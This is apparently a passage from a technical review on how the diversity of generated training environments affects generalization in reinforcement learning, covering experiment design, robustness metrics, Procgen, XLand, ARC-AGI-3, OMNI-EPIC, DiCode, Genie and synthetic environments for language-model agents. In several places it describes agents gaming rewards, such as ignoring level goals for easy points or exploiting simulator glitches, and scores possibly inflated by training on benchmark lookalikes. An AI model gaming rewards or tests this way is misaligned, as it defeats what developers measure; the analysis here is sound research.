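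Jiang and colleagues propose steering the search with a criterion that favours environments the agent can learn from and that differ from those found recently. The criterion also penalises environments that are far from a set of example tasks people care about. If the examples included web pages and household chores, ever larger mazes would score lower. But if the penalty is too strong, the search may skip strange environments that would have been useful stepping stones.

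They also give a way to compare agents that does not depend on the generator. On a fixed set of tasks, one agent is more general than another if it passes more of them and does at least as well on every task the other passes. A developer could use this to compare copies of an agent saved during a run, using tasks from outside the generator. If the run produced only larger and larger mazes, the ANNECS curve could keep rising while the number of other tasks the agent passed stayed the same.

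## Testing whether diversity improves generalization

A generator can score high on diversity without making agents any better in unfamiliar situations. To test whether diversity helps, a developer has to train agents on sets of environments that differ in diversity and little else, then compare the agents on environments from a different source. The SPADE runs could not show whether diversity helps because they also differed in other ways.

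### The decisive experiment

The experiment has six steps.

1. Draw many levels from several generators and discard the unsolvable ones. Let a partly trained reference agent attempt the rest, and sort them into ten bins by its success rate.
2. Build training sets of equal size and difficulty, for example by taking 100 levels from each bin. For a low-diversity set, choose levels that lie close together by the distance under test. For a high-diversity set, choose levels that lie far apart. Build several sets in between.
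3. Train one agent on each set, with the same network, algorithm and number of steps.
4. Test every agent on environments from a different source, such as mazes drawn by people.
5. Repeat with new random seeds and newly chosen levels.
6. Rank the sets by diversity score and by test result, and compute the correlation. Then check whether the score also predicts results for generators that had no part in steps 1 to 5.

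More levels, more practice or better-matched difficulty could each improve the test result without any increase in variety, so the design holds all three fixed. Difficulty is the hardest to control because two sets that are equally hard for the reference agent may differ in difficulty once an agent has trained on one of them. The developer should therefore measure success rates again at several checkpoints.

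A varied training set may also do better on a test because it is more likely to contain a few levels like those in the test. A narrow set of near-copies of the test levels might do even better. This explanation is less plausible if a diversity score predicts results on several unrelated tests.

The experiment also needs many runs. Suppose identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two training sets at the 5% significance level, the developer needs about 64 runs on each. With only five runs on each, the difference would have to be about 20 points to have the same chance of being detected. Extra runs cannot make up for having too few generators. With five generators, even a rank correlation of 0.9 between diversity and test results would not be significant, while with ten, a correlation of about 0.65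 would be.

### Four kinds of test set

The choice of test set determines what a good result means.

| Test set | Example for an agent trained on 13 by 13 mazes | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds from the same generator | Unseen layouts with 50 walls | The agent has not just memorized its training levels |
| Parameters outside the training range | A 21 by 21 grid | Its skills extend to larger or more extreme cases |
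| Levels made by people | The Labyrinth test | Its skills carry over to structures the generator rarely makes |
| New rules | A locked door that needs a key | It can cope with an environment that works differently |

Testing an agent on levels generated from new seeds is the easiest way to check generalization, but the least informative. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that when a seed determines everything about a level, the experimenter can choose only how many seeds to train on. If the agent's success rate falls from 90% on the training levels to 80% on new ones, the experimenter can't tell whether longer routes, more dead ends or unfamiliar items caused the drop. Kirk and colleagues recommend environments that combine random generation with settings the experimenter controls, such as MiniHack.

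Kirk and colleagues illustrate three kinds of generalization with a simulation whose friction and gravity can change. During training, either friction ranges from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity ranges from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with friction at 0.5 and gravity at 1 is *interpolation*, because the agent has practised under those conditions. A test with both at 0.5 is *combinatorial interpolation*, because each value is familiar but the combination is new. A test with friction at 0.2 is *extrapolation*. They expect standard reinforcement learning to fail at extrapolation in most cases, since the agent has no reason to respond correctly to values it has never encountered.

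In this example, varying friction and gravity together in training would make the training set more diverse and turn the test with both at 0.5 into ordinary interpolation. Some of the benefit of diversity may therefore come from covering the test conditions in advance. Such coverage is limited because, as Jiang and colleagues note, a simulator with adjustable settings can provide experience only within the domain its designers built it for.

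Hand-designed levels avoid some of these problems, but there are usually only a handful, so one odd maze can change the ranking of two methods. Rutherford and colleagues also object that such levels are arbitrary and do not test an agent's worst-case robustness.

### Scoring an agent on its worst levels

Rutherford and colleagues proposed a test that measures robustness directly.

1. Draw 10,000 random levels that are solvable.
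2. Run the agent for ten episodes on each.
3. Pick out the α% of levels with the lowest success rates.
4. Run the agent again on those levels, and report its average success in the fresh episodes only.

The result is the *conditional value at risk* at level α. When α is 100, it is the average success rate. Each agent has its own worst levels, so two agents may be scored on different mazes.

In the invented example below, two agents have the same average but very different tails.

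| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 9,000 of the levels | 90% | 100% |
| Success on the other 1,000 | 90% | 0% |
| Average | 90% | 90% |
| Worst 10% | 90% | 0% |

Agent A occasionally fails on every kind of level, while Agent B has never learned to handle one kind. A developer who looked only at the average would consider them equal. The training methods compared in JaxNav showed the same pattern.

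The fresh episodes in step 4 correct for bad luck. Agent A succeeds 90% of the time on every level, but with ten episodes per level, it will fail four or more times on about 128 of the 10,000 levels by chance. If the developer picked the worst 1% of levels and reused the original episodes, Agent A would appear to succeed only 58% of the time on those levels. Fresh episodes would bring the figure back to about 90%.

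Rutherford and colleagues compare two agents in a chart that counts, for every pair of values x and y, the levels that one agent solves x% of the time and the other solves y% of the time. The chart shows whether one agent is better on almost every level or whether the two fail on different levels, which neither the average nor the tail shows.

The protocol still tests agents only on what the generator produces. Walls with a single gap are so rare among random 13 by 13 layouts that a sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. An agent that always failed at such walls could therefore get a perfect score at every α.

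### How many levels close the gap

The earliest large experiments varied the number of training levels. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent must get past obstacles to a coin at the far end. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one more agent on a new random level in every episode, all for 256 million steps. They did the same with RandomMazes, where the mazes measure from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 cells and the agent sees only the 9 by 9 patch around it. The table gives the percentage of levels the agents solved.

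| Training levels | CoinRun: training levels | CoinRun: new levels | RandomMazes: training levels | RandomMazes: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| New level every episode | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

The difference between the two columns for each game is the *generalization gap*. An agent trained on 100 CoinRun levels solved almost all of them but failed a third of new ones. The gap had nearly closed at 16,000 training levels in CoinRun and at 128,000 in the mazes.

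The CoinRun experiment comes close to being decisive because it changed the number of levels while keeping the generator, the number of steps and the mix of difficulty the same. But the number of levels is not a measure of diversity. The most common diversity score, the mean distance between pairs, is on average the same for 100 random levels as for 16,000, even though success on new levels rose from 67% to 98%. A score that grows as a sample covers more of the generator's range, such as a count of occupied chart cells, would at least have increased.

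The number of levels needed also depends on the agent. The figures above come from a deeper network. A three-layer network trained on 16,000 CoinRun levels solved only 87.6% of new ones. With the training set fixed at 500 levels, Cobbe and colleagues improved results on new levels by covering parts of the image with coloured rectangles and by replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones. A developer who changes the training algorithm along with the levels therefore can't attribute an improvement to the levels.

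Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the work to *Procgen*, a suite of 16 generated games. They trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game for 200 million steps, and found that closing the generalization gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In a separate experiment, agents played levels in a fixed order and returned to the first level after every failure. They became competent at the first several levels in most games, but almost nothing they had learned carried over when the levels came in random order.

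*Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) compares Procgen with MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. In MiniGrid, 1,000 training levels were enough for similar performance on seen and unseen levels, while Procgen required more than 10,000. The paper links this to the greater variability of Procgen's levels. If that is right, the number of levels an agent needs to close the gap between seen and unseen levels is a measure of how varied the generator is for that agent, though an imperfect one. Agents needed more levels for the plain mazes of RandomMazes than for CoinRun, possibly because they have to remember where they have been in a maze.

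More training levels can still help after the gap between training and test scores has closed. In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder game with several coins per level, agents that trained on 25,600 levels scored 12.2 on both training and test levels. Agents that got a new level every episode scored about 16 on both. Kirk and colleagues point out that an agent that acts at random everywhere also has a gap of zero. They recommend reporting the gap only alongside the test score.

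Procgen's training times also give a rough estimate of the compute the decisive experiment would need. One training run takes about 24 hours on a GPU, or three hours at the easy setting, so ten generators with 64 runs each would take roughly 15,000 GPU-hours, or 1,900 at the easy setting.

### From generated levels to human-made ones

In all of these experiments, the test levels came from the same generator as the training levels. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues also tested agents on levels made by people. They studied the human-made levels for simple versions of four arcade games, then wrote a generator for each game with a difficulty setting from 0 to 1. Some agents trained at a fixed difficulty. For others, the difficulty rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss.

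The table shows the better agent for each game on the hardest generated levels. Scores are percentages of the maximum, and the last column gives the average score on five human-made levels.

| Game | Training difficulty | New generated levels | Human-made levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | fixed | 63 | 64 |
| Zelda | progressive | 66 | 29 |
| Boulderdash | fixed | 28 | 14 |
| Frogs | progressive | 57 | 0 |

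The clearest failure to generalize was in Frogs, where the agent crossed the road and river in 57% of attempts on hard generated levels but never on a human-made level. The Solarfox agent did equally well on both kinds of level, although this result comes from a single training run.

The number of possible levels did not help predict these results. Each generator could produce about 10⁸ levels at low difficulty and 10²⁴ at high difficulty. In Zelda, agents trained on four human-made levels scored 1.91 out of 8 on the fifth, while agents trained on an endless supply of generated levels scored below 1. The four-level agents did much worse on generated levels, so they had not learned the game better in general. The comparison is weak because it uses only one test level, but it suggests that training on a few levels similar to the test level can help more than training on many varied ones.

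To look for an explanation, Justesen and colleagues mapped 1,000 generated levels of each game together with the human-made ones. They reduced each level's tiles to two numbers, so that similar levels lay close together. In Boulderdash, all five human-made levels lay far from the generated ones, which fits the agent's drop in score. In Zelda, the human-made levels lay among the generated ones, yet the agent's score fell by more than half. In Frogs, four of the five lay near a cluster of generated levels, and the agent still failed on all of them. The fifth started on a river, which the generator never produced. Distance on the map therefore predicted the test result in some games but not others, as one would expect from a measure that compares tiles and ignores what the agent has to do.

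### Larger and more complex pools of tasks

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world that varies the games as well as the levels. It tracked agents by percentiles of their scores on held-out tasks, so that a high average could not hide failures. The final agents failed completely on only a small share of the tasks, which were also impossible for people. With a little further training, they adapted quickly to complex tasks outside the training distribution. These results show what training on very varied tasks can achieve, but they do not establish that the variety caused the agents to generalize.

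*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, comes closer to doing so. The team added rules that differ from game to game. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, a purple cube may replace them both. The agent, AdA, often has to discover such rules by experimenting. It gets several attempts at each task and remembers the earlier ones, but its network does not change during the test.

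In one experiment, the team trained networks of the same size on two pools of tasks:

- The small pool combined 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, which makes 200 million tasks.
- The large pool combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games, which makes 25 billion tasks.

Agents from the large pool scored higher on held-out tasks. The improvement was clearest at the 20th percentile, among the tasks they found hard, and it was greater for the larger of two networks. The team suggests that large networks are especially prone to overfitting a small pool. An agent could overfit even 200 million tasks because each world in the small pool recurs in up to 50,000 of them. The number of distinct parts may have mattered more than the number of combinations.

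A second experiment compared a simpler and a more complex pool of equal size. Larger networks brought less benefit in the simpler pool, and the team concluded that low complexity can become a bottleneck. However, it tested each agent on tasks from the pool it had trained on, so the result does not show that training on more complex tasks improves performance on a shared test. Both experiments used a single random seed per condition, which the team justified by the low variation it had seen between seeds.

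Most of the held-out tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks, but the team also wrote 30 by hand. AdA improved over repeated attempts at about the same rate as human players on most of these 30 tasks. It could not solve one task that people could, which requires using one object as a tool to move another. Situations like this are extremely rare in XLand. Even a pool of 25 billion tasks can therefore provide too little practice in a particular skill, and a test set drawn from the same pool would be unlikely to reveal the problem.

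### ARC-AGI-3 as a test from a different source

The ARC Prize Foundation launched a larger human-made test in March 2026. Its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Ten members of the public attempted each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them solved completely. It made 25 games public and kept 110 private. The private games share few mechanics with the public ones.

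The designers tested novelty by asking whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. If so, the games were probably too similar. The test compares what a player has to do, so two mazes that differ only in the position of their walls would fail. In theory, the threshold is very lenient. A program that solves both games also solves each one alone, so it can't be shorter than the shortest solution to either. If all the programs were as short as possible, the test would reject a pair only when one program solved both games with no extra code. Real programs contain some unnecessary code, so in practice the test can reject more pairs.

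The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with a typical successful person. A model that takes 100 actions on a level where the person took 10 gets (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. The table compares the launch scores with those for November, from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Developer | March 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6: 0.50% | Claude Fable 5.2: 97.72% |
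| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: 0.40% | Gemini 4 Carbon: 99.09% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 0.20% | GPT-6.2: 100% |

Part of the increase comes from how the models are tested. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September report, the model scored 62.7% on the standard set-up, which lets it keep only the notes it chooses to write. When the set-up also preserved its internal reasoning between turns, it scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. The November figures probably come from this second set-up, since they include a score of 99.95% for GPT-6. Even 62.7% is far above the launch scores.

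These scores show that models can now master unfamiliar games that people designed, but they don't show whether varied training environments are the reason. The models also differ in size, data and training methods. Developers could also have trained them on generated lookalikes, which *ARC-AGI-3* warns would raise scores without improving performance elsewhere. The foundation believes something similar happened with its two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3 used those tests' numerical colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. If a model has practised on enough lookalikes, testing it on a human-made game is little different from testing it on a new seed of a familiar generator.

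Scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which consist of static puzzles, are a poor guide to scores on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of interactive games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

A developer could still use ARC-AGI-3 for step 4 of the decisive experiment by training copies of one model on sets of environments that differ only in diversity. The strongest models would be unsuitable because they have almost no room to improve, but a smaller model that starts at a few per cent would have enough room for a difference to appear.

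## Environments written as code for agents in simulated worlds

Most of the generators described so far vary a level's layout but keep its rules fixed. XLand varied the rules too, but only by recombining parts its designers supplied. When a language model writes the environment's program, the rules, goals and rewards can all change along with the layout. The parameter θ from the first section is then a piece of code that can define the transition function and the reward.

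In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Zhang and colleagues describe a simulated world with an agent, a ball and a moving target. One program rewards the agent when the ball hits the target, while another requires it to steer the ball around the target and penalizes contact. The two worlds look identical, but a policy that is perfect in one fails in the other. A program could also add rules to the 13 by 13 maze that no arrangement of walls can create, such as a door that opens only after the agent has visited two corners.

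A model could write endless programs, and many would be broken, impossible or pointless. *OMNI* (2023) proposed using a language model to pick tasks that are both learnable and worthwhile, but it chose from a narrow range of environments. Its successor, *OMNI-EPIC*, also uses the model to write the environments.

### From a proposal to a trained agent

The system repeats six steps.

1. *Propose a task.* It picks an archived task at random, retrieves the tasks most similar to it, including ones that agents failed, and asks a language model for a new task that is both learnable and interesting.
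2. *Write the code.* The model turns the description into a Python program that builds the world, updates it at each step, gives the reward and ends the attempt.
3. *Check that it runs.* If the program causes an error, the model receives the error message and rewrites the code, up to five times.
4. *Judge its interest.* A language model compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive. The system discards the task if the model does not find it interestingly new.
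5. *Train.* A simulated R2-D2 robot, which can move, turn and jump, starts from the policy for the most similar solved task and practises the new one.
6. *Archive.* A separate function, also written by the model, checks for success. If the robot failed, the model revises the task and the robot tries again. The archive keeps solved tasks and those that still defeat the robot after several revisions.

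The success check is separate from the reward because agents often receive rewards for partial progress. In a running task, the reward may depend on speed, while the check tests only whether the robot has passed a certain point.

In one of five runs with training, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the system rejected one as uninteresting. Later tasks reflected these results. After the robot had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, the model generated a bridge with both, and the robot learned that too. After the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks did not involve pushing.

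The success checks are fallible. In a study, 50 participants agreed with them 72.7% of the time. At that rate, people would dispute about six of the 22 verdicts in the run above.

### A language model as the judge of interest

To measure diversity, Faldor and colleagues converted each task's description and code into an embedding, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, and counted the occupied cells of a grid. They compared the full system with one version without an archive and another without the requests for interesting tasks or the checks that tasks were interesting. The full system filled more cells than either version at several grid sizes.

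That result is weaker than it sounds. They ran each version only three times, so the exact one-sided p-value can't be lower than 0.05, even if every run of one version scores higher than every run of the other. The reported value is below 0.05, so it presumably comes from an approximation. They also trained no agents in these runs and assumed that every task would be solved, so the count may include tasks that no robot could learn. Distances between embeddings of text and code can also reflect a task's story more than the skill it requires.

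One reason to use a model as judge is that p(1−p) does not rule out near-copies, such as endless ball-kicking tasks with the goal in slightly different places. Researchers have tried to define interest with a formula, but according to *OMNI-EPIC*, optimizing for such formulas has led to pathological results. A language model has learned many human judgements about what is worth doing, and these may be harder to reduce to a formula and exploit.

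Using a language model both to filter tasks and to measure the outcome can bias the results. Faldor and colleagues tracked progress with their stricter version of ANNECS, which counts a solved task only if a language model rates it as interesting. The full system scored higher than both reduced versions, and its count kept rising throughout five runs. But it had already used a language model to discard uninteresting tasks, so part of its lead over the version without that filter followed from how the metric was defined. Ratings from people, or tests of whether the tasks improved an agent elsewhere, would be more independent measures.

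A task that a model judges interesting may also be of little use to an agent. One cluster of generated tasks involved fetching objects outdoors, in connected rooms or on two levels joined by a ramp, with time limits of three or five minutes. The ramp may require a new skill, but a longer time limit probably does not. The judging model also compares each new task only with the archived tasks that have the closest embeddings, so the comparison may leave out an old task that requires the same actions but has a different story.

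The experiments used a separate specialist robot for each task, and the paper provides no evidence about generalization across tasks. The experiments therefore cannot show whether the extra variety would improve a single agent.

### New levels for Craftax

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, by Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), trains a single agent. In open-ended worlds, agents often improve rapidly at first and then plateau. The paper attributes this to a lack of suitable experience, which better learning algorithms alone do not supply.

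Its test world is *Craftax*, a survival game in which the agent gathers resources, crafts tools, fights monsters and descends through nine floors. The game generates a new map from each random seed, but the order of progress is fixed. For example, an agent needs iron to make iron armour, and it seldom survives long on the lower floors without armour.

DiCode uses a language model to write easier or more focused versions of the game Craftax. Each level is a program that can choose the starting floor, give the agent equipment, place monsters, change how much damage they do and set a goal. The program generates a new map for every attempt, whereas in earlier work on Craftax a level was a seed that fixed one map.

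1. *Choose a parent level.* The agent must succeed in at least half its attempts on the parent, and in less than a quarter on every level already derived from it. Among the levels that qualify, the chance of selection is proportional to p(1−p).
2. *Describe a new level.* The model receives the parent's description and the agent's success rates, both on that level and in the ordinary game. It then describes a small change in words.
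3. *Write and test the program.* About 60% of the programs run without errors. DiCode discards the rest, because repairing them cost more than it gained.
4. *Train.* The agent always spends 20% of its training steps on ordinary Craftax. The rest go to new levels and to archived ones, which DiCode replays according to their learnability.

Under the parent rule, the system keeps creating new levels from one the agent can handle until one of these offspring becomes reasonably learnable. The system then uses other levels as parents, so no single lineage dominates.

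For example, in one sequence of levels, Level 112 gave the agent iron, coal, a crafting table and a furnace, and required it to make iron armour and go down one floor. Its offspring, Level 143, removed the iron, coal and workstations. Level 287 also required the agent to kill eight monsters before the way down opened. Level 532 started one floor lower and required the agent to go on and fight a gnome.

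A program can run and still contain mistakes. Level 287 lists placing a table and placing a furnace as already achieved, although the level contains neither and the agent has to place both. DiCode does not reward achievements that a level marks as complete, so the agent presumably got no reward for these two necessary steps.

### The ignored goals

Early on, agents ignored the goals of the generated levels. Craftax gives frequent small rewards for things like eating and collecting wood, so an agent could score well on a level about iron armour without ever making any. Its low success rate could mean either that the level was too hard or that the agent was earning its reward elsewhere, so the model based its next levels on a false measure of difficulty.

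Mitsides and colleagues solved this by ending the attempt when the agent reaches the goal and paying a bonus:

bonus = max(d, 2 × R)

Here R is the agent's latest average return in ordinary Craftax, and d is a fixed minimum. An agent that averages 40 points in the ordinary game gets 80 points for completing a level's goal. The bonus grows with the agent's ability, so it remains the largest reward available.

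The problem could affect any method that selects levels by p(1−p). A success rate measures what an agent can do only if the reward makes success worth pursuing. None of the paper's ablations (experiments that remove or replace one part of a system) removes the bonus, so the size of its effect is unknown.

### A 17% gain, and where it came from

Each method trained agents for two billion steps, with eight runs per method. On 1,024 unseen Craftax maps, DiCode's agents had a mean return of 48.55, 17% higher than the best baseline's 41.59.

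| Achievement | DiCode | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Make iron armour | 47% | 15% |
| Enter the Gnomish Mines | 32% | 9% |
| Defeat a gnome warrior | 15% | 0% |
| Defeat a gnome archer | 11% | 0% |
| Make a diamond sword | 6% | 3% |

The best baseline was the same agent trained without a curriculum on ordinary Craftax, with a new map for every attempt. Domain randomization, prioritized level replay and sampling for learnability did no better. These methods could choose only among random seeds. A seed affects the terrain but not what the agent must craft or fight, so choosing layouts well did not provide the missing experience, which depended on equipment and monsters. Sampling for learnability also spent some of its steps testing levels instead of learning.

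The gnomes live on the third of nine floors, although the paper calls fighting them a late-game task. The rewards for all the achievements add up to a maximum of 226 points, of which DiCode's agents earned about 21% and the best baseline about 18%.

The ablations help explain the gain.

| Version | Mean return |
|---|---|
| Full DiCode | 48.55 |
| Starting levels that specify only goals | 47.3 |
| Parents chosen at random | 46.44 |
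| Smaller language model (80 billion parameters) | 45.88 |
| Smallest language model (30 billion parameters) | 44.38 |
| Model may change only the goal | 42.82 |
| Ordinary Craftax, no generated levels | 41.59 |
| Model receives no parent level or success rates | 41.12 |

Most of the gain disappeared when the model could set goals but not change the world. Starting equipment and weaker monsters let an agent practise a late skill before mastering all the earlier ones. Choosing parents at random lowered the average by only two points, but success against gnome warriors fell from 14.7% to 0.6%, and against archers from 11.2% to 0.1%. As with the agents' worst levels in the previous section, these losses were barely visible in the average.

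In the bottom row, levels written by a model without information about the agent gave no benefit over ordinary training. The paper reports no diversity score for those levels, so they may have been repetitive, or varied but badly matched to the agent.

DiCode had two advantages over the methods it was compared with. Its language model received a full description of Craftax's rules, with instructions to improve performance in the ordinary game. It also had more time, since a DiCode run took about 32 hours, including 14 for compiling new programs, while ordinary training took about nine. Ordinary training could have run for about seven billion steps in 32 hours, but the paper does not report how well the agent would have performed after that many.

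A fifth of training took place in the target game and all the test maps came from that game, so the result is evidence of a better curriculum for one world. No test measured whether the agent became more capable in any other game.

### Worlds without an engine

OMNI-EPIC and DiCode both run their generated code on an existing *engine*, the program that handles movement, collisions and other basic rules. A *learned world simulator* replaces the engine with a neural network that generates each video frame from a description of the world, the earlier frames and the user's latest action.

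Google DeepMind (2024) presented its simulator Genie 2 as a route to a "limitless curriculum of novel worlds" for agents. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) claimed that its successor could generate an "unprecedented diversity" of interactive environments. Genie 3 produces 24 frames a second from a text prompt and stays largely consistent for a few minutes. The announcement compares it with other systems on resolution, control and response time, but gives no figure for diversity. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) found more generally that methods for checking the correctness of generated environments were well established, while the evaluation of diversity and fidelity remained under-researched.

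One possible measure is the similarity between generated videos. A developer could generate worlds from many prompts, send the same actions to each, embed the videos and compute a Vendi score. This would reveal a simulator that gives every forest the same trees, but it would mostly measure appearance. In *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), one task in a Genie 3 world was to find a lollipop in a candy store, and another was to reach a red mushroom in a natural landscape. The videos would look very different, although both tasks require finding an object and moving towards it.

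SIMA 2 is an agent built on Google's Gemini model that acts through keyboard and mouse commands. Its developers trained it on navigation tasks in Genie 3's urban worlds and tested it in natural ones. A Gemini model watched each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100. Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the held-out tasks.

This is early evidence that an agent can learn something in a generated world that is useful in a different-looking one. However, the experiment did not include a less varied set of worlds for comparison, so variety may not be the cause of the transfer. The transfer could also mean that the urban and natural worlds posed much the same problem. The training and test scores came from the same kind of judge, so some of the improvement may reflect that kind of judge's biases.

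The team's work in *ASKA*, a commercial survival game, is a firmer test of the training method, though not of Genie. A Gemini model again set tasks and scored attempts, but the game's own rules determined what the agent could build. After training, people gave the agent instructions for advancing through the game, and it got much further than before, building a shelter within an hour.

Learned simulators can also work in text. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), training in about 4,000 simulated environments raised agents' scores on two benchmarks by 4.3 and 7.1 points. The gains were smaller when the simulator did not receive a detailed starting state, which suggests that the simulator's accuracy mattered.

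Google announced Genie 4 in October 2026. It adds sound and more realistic physics, according to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026). Google first opened it only to selected testers, then extended access to some paying subscribers in November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). More users will produce more worlds, but the number of worlds was a poor measure of diversity for *No Man's Sky*.

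### Errors that look like novelty

A learned simulator can produce something new because it fails to retain what it generated earlier. Willison (2024) described an extreme case in Oasis, an imitation of *Minecraft* that generated each frame from the one before. Whenever the player looked straight up or down, Oasis lost the scene and generated a different world. Genie 3's visual memory reaches back about a minute, and its errors tend to accumulate. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Google acknowledges objects and details can still drift in Genie 4. It gives the hypothetical example of a visitor to a castle who turns a corner, comes back and finds an extra tower.

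Most of the novelty measures in the earlier sections would count that tower as novel, because it changes the embedding of the video, puts the agent in an unfamiliar state and raises the error of a model that predicts the next observation. A simulator with a poor memory could therefore score higher on novelty than one with a good memory.

A test for learnability would catch some of these errors, such as objects that move at random whenever the agent looks away, because earlier experience does not help the agent predict where they will be. Errors that follow a pattern are harder to detect. If a locked door tended to vanish whenever the agent turned around, the agent could learn to spin on the spot instead of looking for the key. This behavior would be new, learnable and well rewarded, but useless in any world where doors don't vanish.

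A developer could check whether a simulated world stays consistent by having the agent walk away from a place, return by the same route and compare the two views. If nothing in the scene moves and the light is constant, any difference is an error. The developer could measure how much the views differ after 10, 30 and 90 seconds, and distrust any novelty score that this drift could explain. Testing the agent in a conventional engine would catch habits like spinning.

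### The engine's limits and the model's habits

A conventional engine avoids these errors but restricts what a language model can invent. DiCode's model uses 15 building commands and 12 numerical settings. The model can double a zombie's strength or surround it with lava, but cannot make it fly, because the engine's code controls movement. Mitsides and colleagues accept this limit in return for consistent rules. OMNI-EPIC's model writes more of the program but still depends on one physics simulator. In principle, it could write a new simulator, since Python can express any computation.

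Learned simulators have different limits. Genie 3 offers an agent few kinds of action and has difficulty simulating several interacting agents. It also runs for only minutes at a time, so it could not support the hour-long shelter task from *ASKA*.

Rabii and Cook's theorem gives an upper bound on the complexity of a level, but the bound hardly limits complexity here because the generator now includes the language model. DiCode's model has 235 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each, or about 1.9 trillion bits. The bound also applies to anything the generator could produce, not specifically to the levels the model tends to write, which are the ones a developer gets.

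Those tendencies can limit diversity much more than the engine does. The model in SPADE could write many kinds of Python programs, but without outside documents it kept returning to the same maze. OMNI-EPIC covered fewer cells without its archive, and DiCode lost its advantage without information about the agent. In all three systems, the model did better when its prompt included material it had not just generated.

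An archive can help a model avoid repeating itself, but it does not show which kinds of task the model never proposes, and a judge with similar training may miss them too. A developer could ask people to write a few hundred tasks for the same engine, then count how many have no close match in the archive. That count would help separate gaps caused by the model from limits of the engine, because the human-written tasks would show that the engine can support what is missing.

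## Environment collections for language-model agents

OMNI-EPIC and DiCode wrote worlds for simulated robots and game characters. Developers also train language models to act as agents in ordinary software, where an action may be a command such as "cancel order 118" or a tap on a screen. One environment might be an online shop and another a clinic's appointment book. Researchers have built collections of hundreds of such environments because they expect an agent trained in many of them to cope with one it has never seen.

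### Turning a shop into an environment

A language model can simulate an environment, such as a shop, by making up a reply to each command, or it can write a program that produces the replies. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys both approaches. Free-text replies are easy to produce but may contradict one another, while a program enforces its rules and gives the same result each time. Most large collections therefore use programs.

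Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) produced 1,000 environments in five steps with Agent World Model, a system they describe in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*.

1. *Scenario.* Starting from the names of 100 popular websites, a language model proposes further applications.
2. *Tasks.* For each application, the model writes ten specific requests that a user might make.
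3. *Database.* The model designs the tables that the tasks need and fills them with sample records. A task about cancelling an order, for example, needs a table of orders with a status column.
4. *Tools.* The model writes about 35 commands that read or change the database.
5. *Checker.* For each task, a piece of code compares the database before and after the agent's attempt. A language model reads this comparison and the record of the attempt, then awards 1 for success, 0.1 for partial success or 0 for failure.

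As in OMNI-EPIC, the model gets up to five tries to repair a program that crashes. Each environment costs about $0.57. Many environments still contain bugs that do not cause an immediate crash. In a sample of 100, one judging model found bugs in 74 environments and another in 83, although the bugs blocked only an estimated 14.0% and 11.5% of tasks, respectively.

*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) starts from existing collections of tasks. A language model infers what kind of software each task belongs to and writes that software. A testing agent then sends the program 100 requests, some of them deliberately invalid, and a second agent inspects the code and judges each response. EnvScaler discards programs that pass less than 85% of these tests. Each checker is a short function that tests one condition, and the reward is the share of conditions met.

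*GUI-GENESIS* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) creates environments by copying real software. An agent attempts a task in a small app inside WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, and a model rebuilds the recorded screens as a web application. Even a failed attempt records what the app looks like. The rebuilt app calculates the reward from its own internal variables. In the paper's example, the task is to order a beef burger without onions, and the agent gets half the reward if the cart contains a burger and half if it contains no onions. By that formula, an agent that ordered nothing would earn half the reward, which shows how easily an automatic checker can reward the wrong thing.

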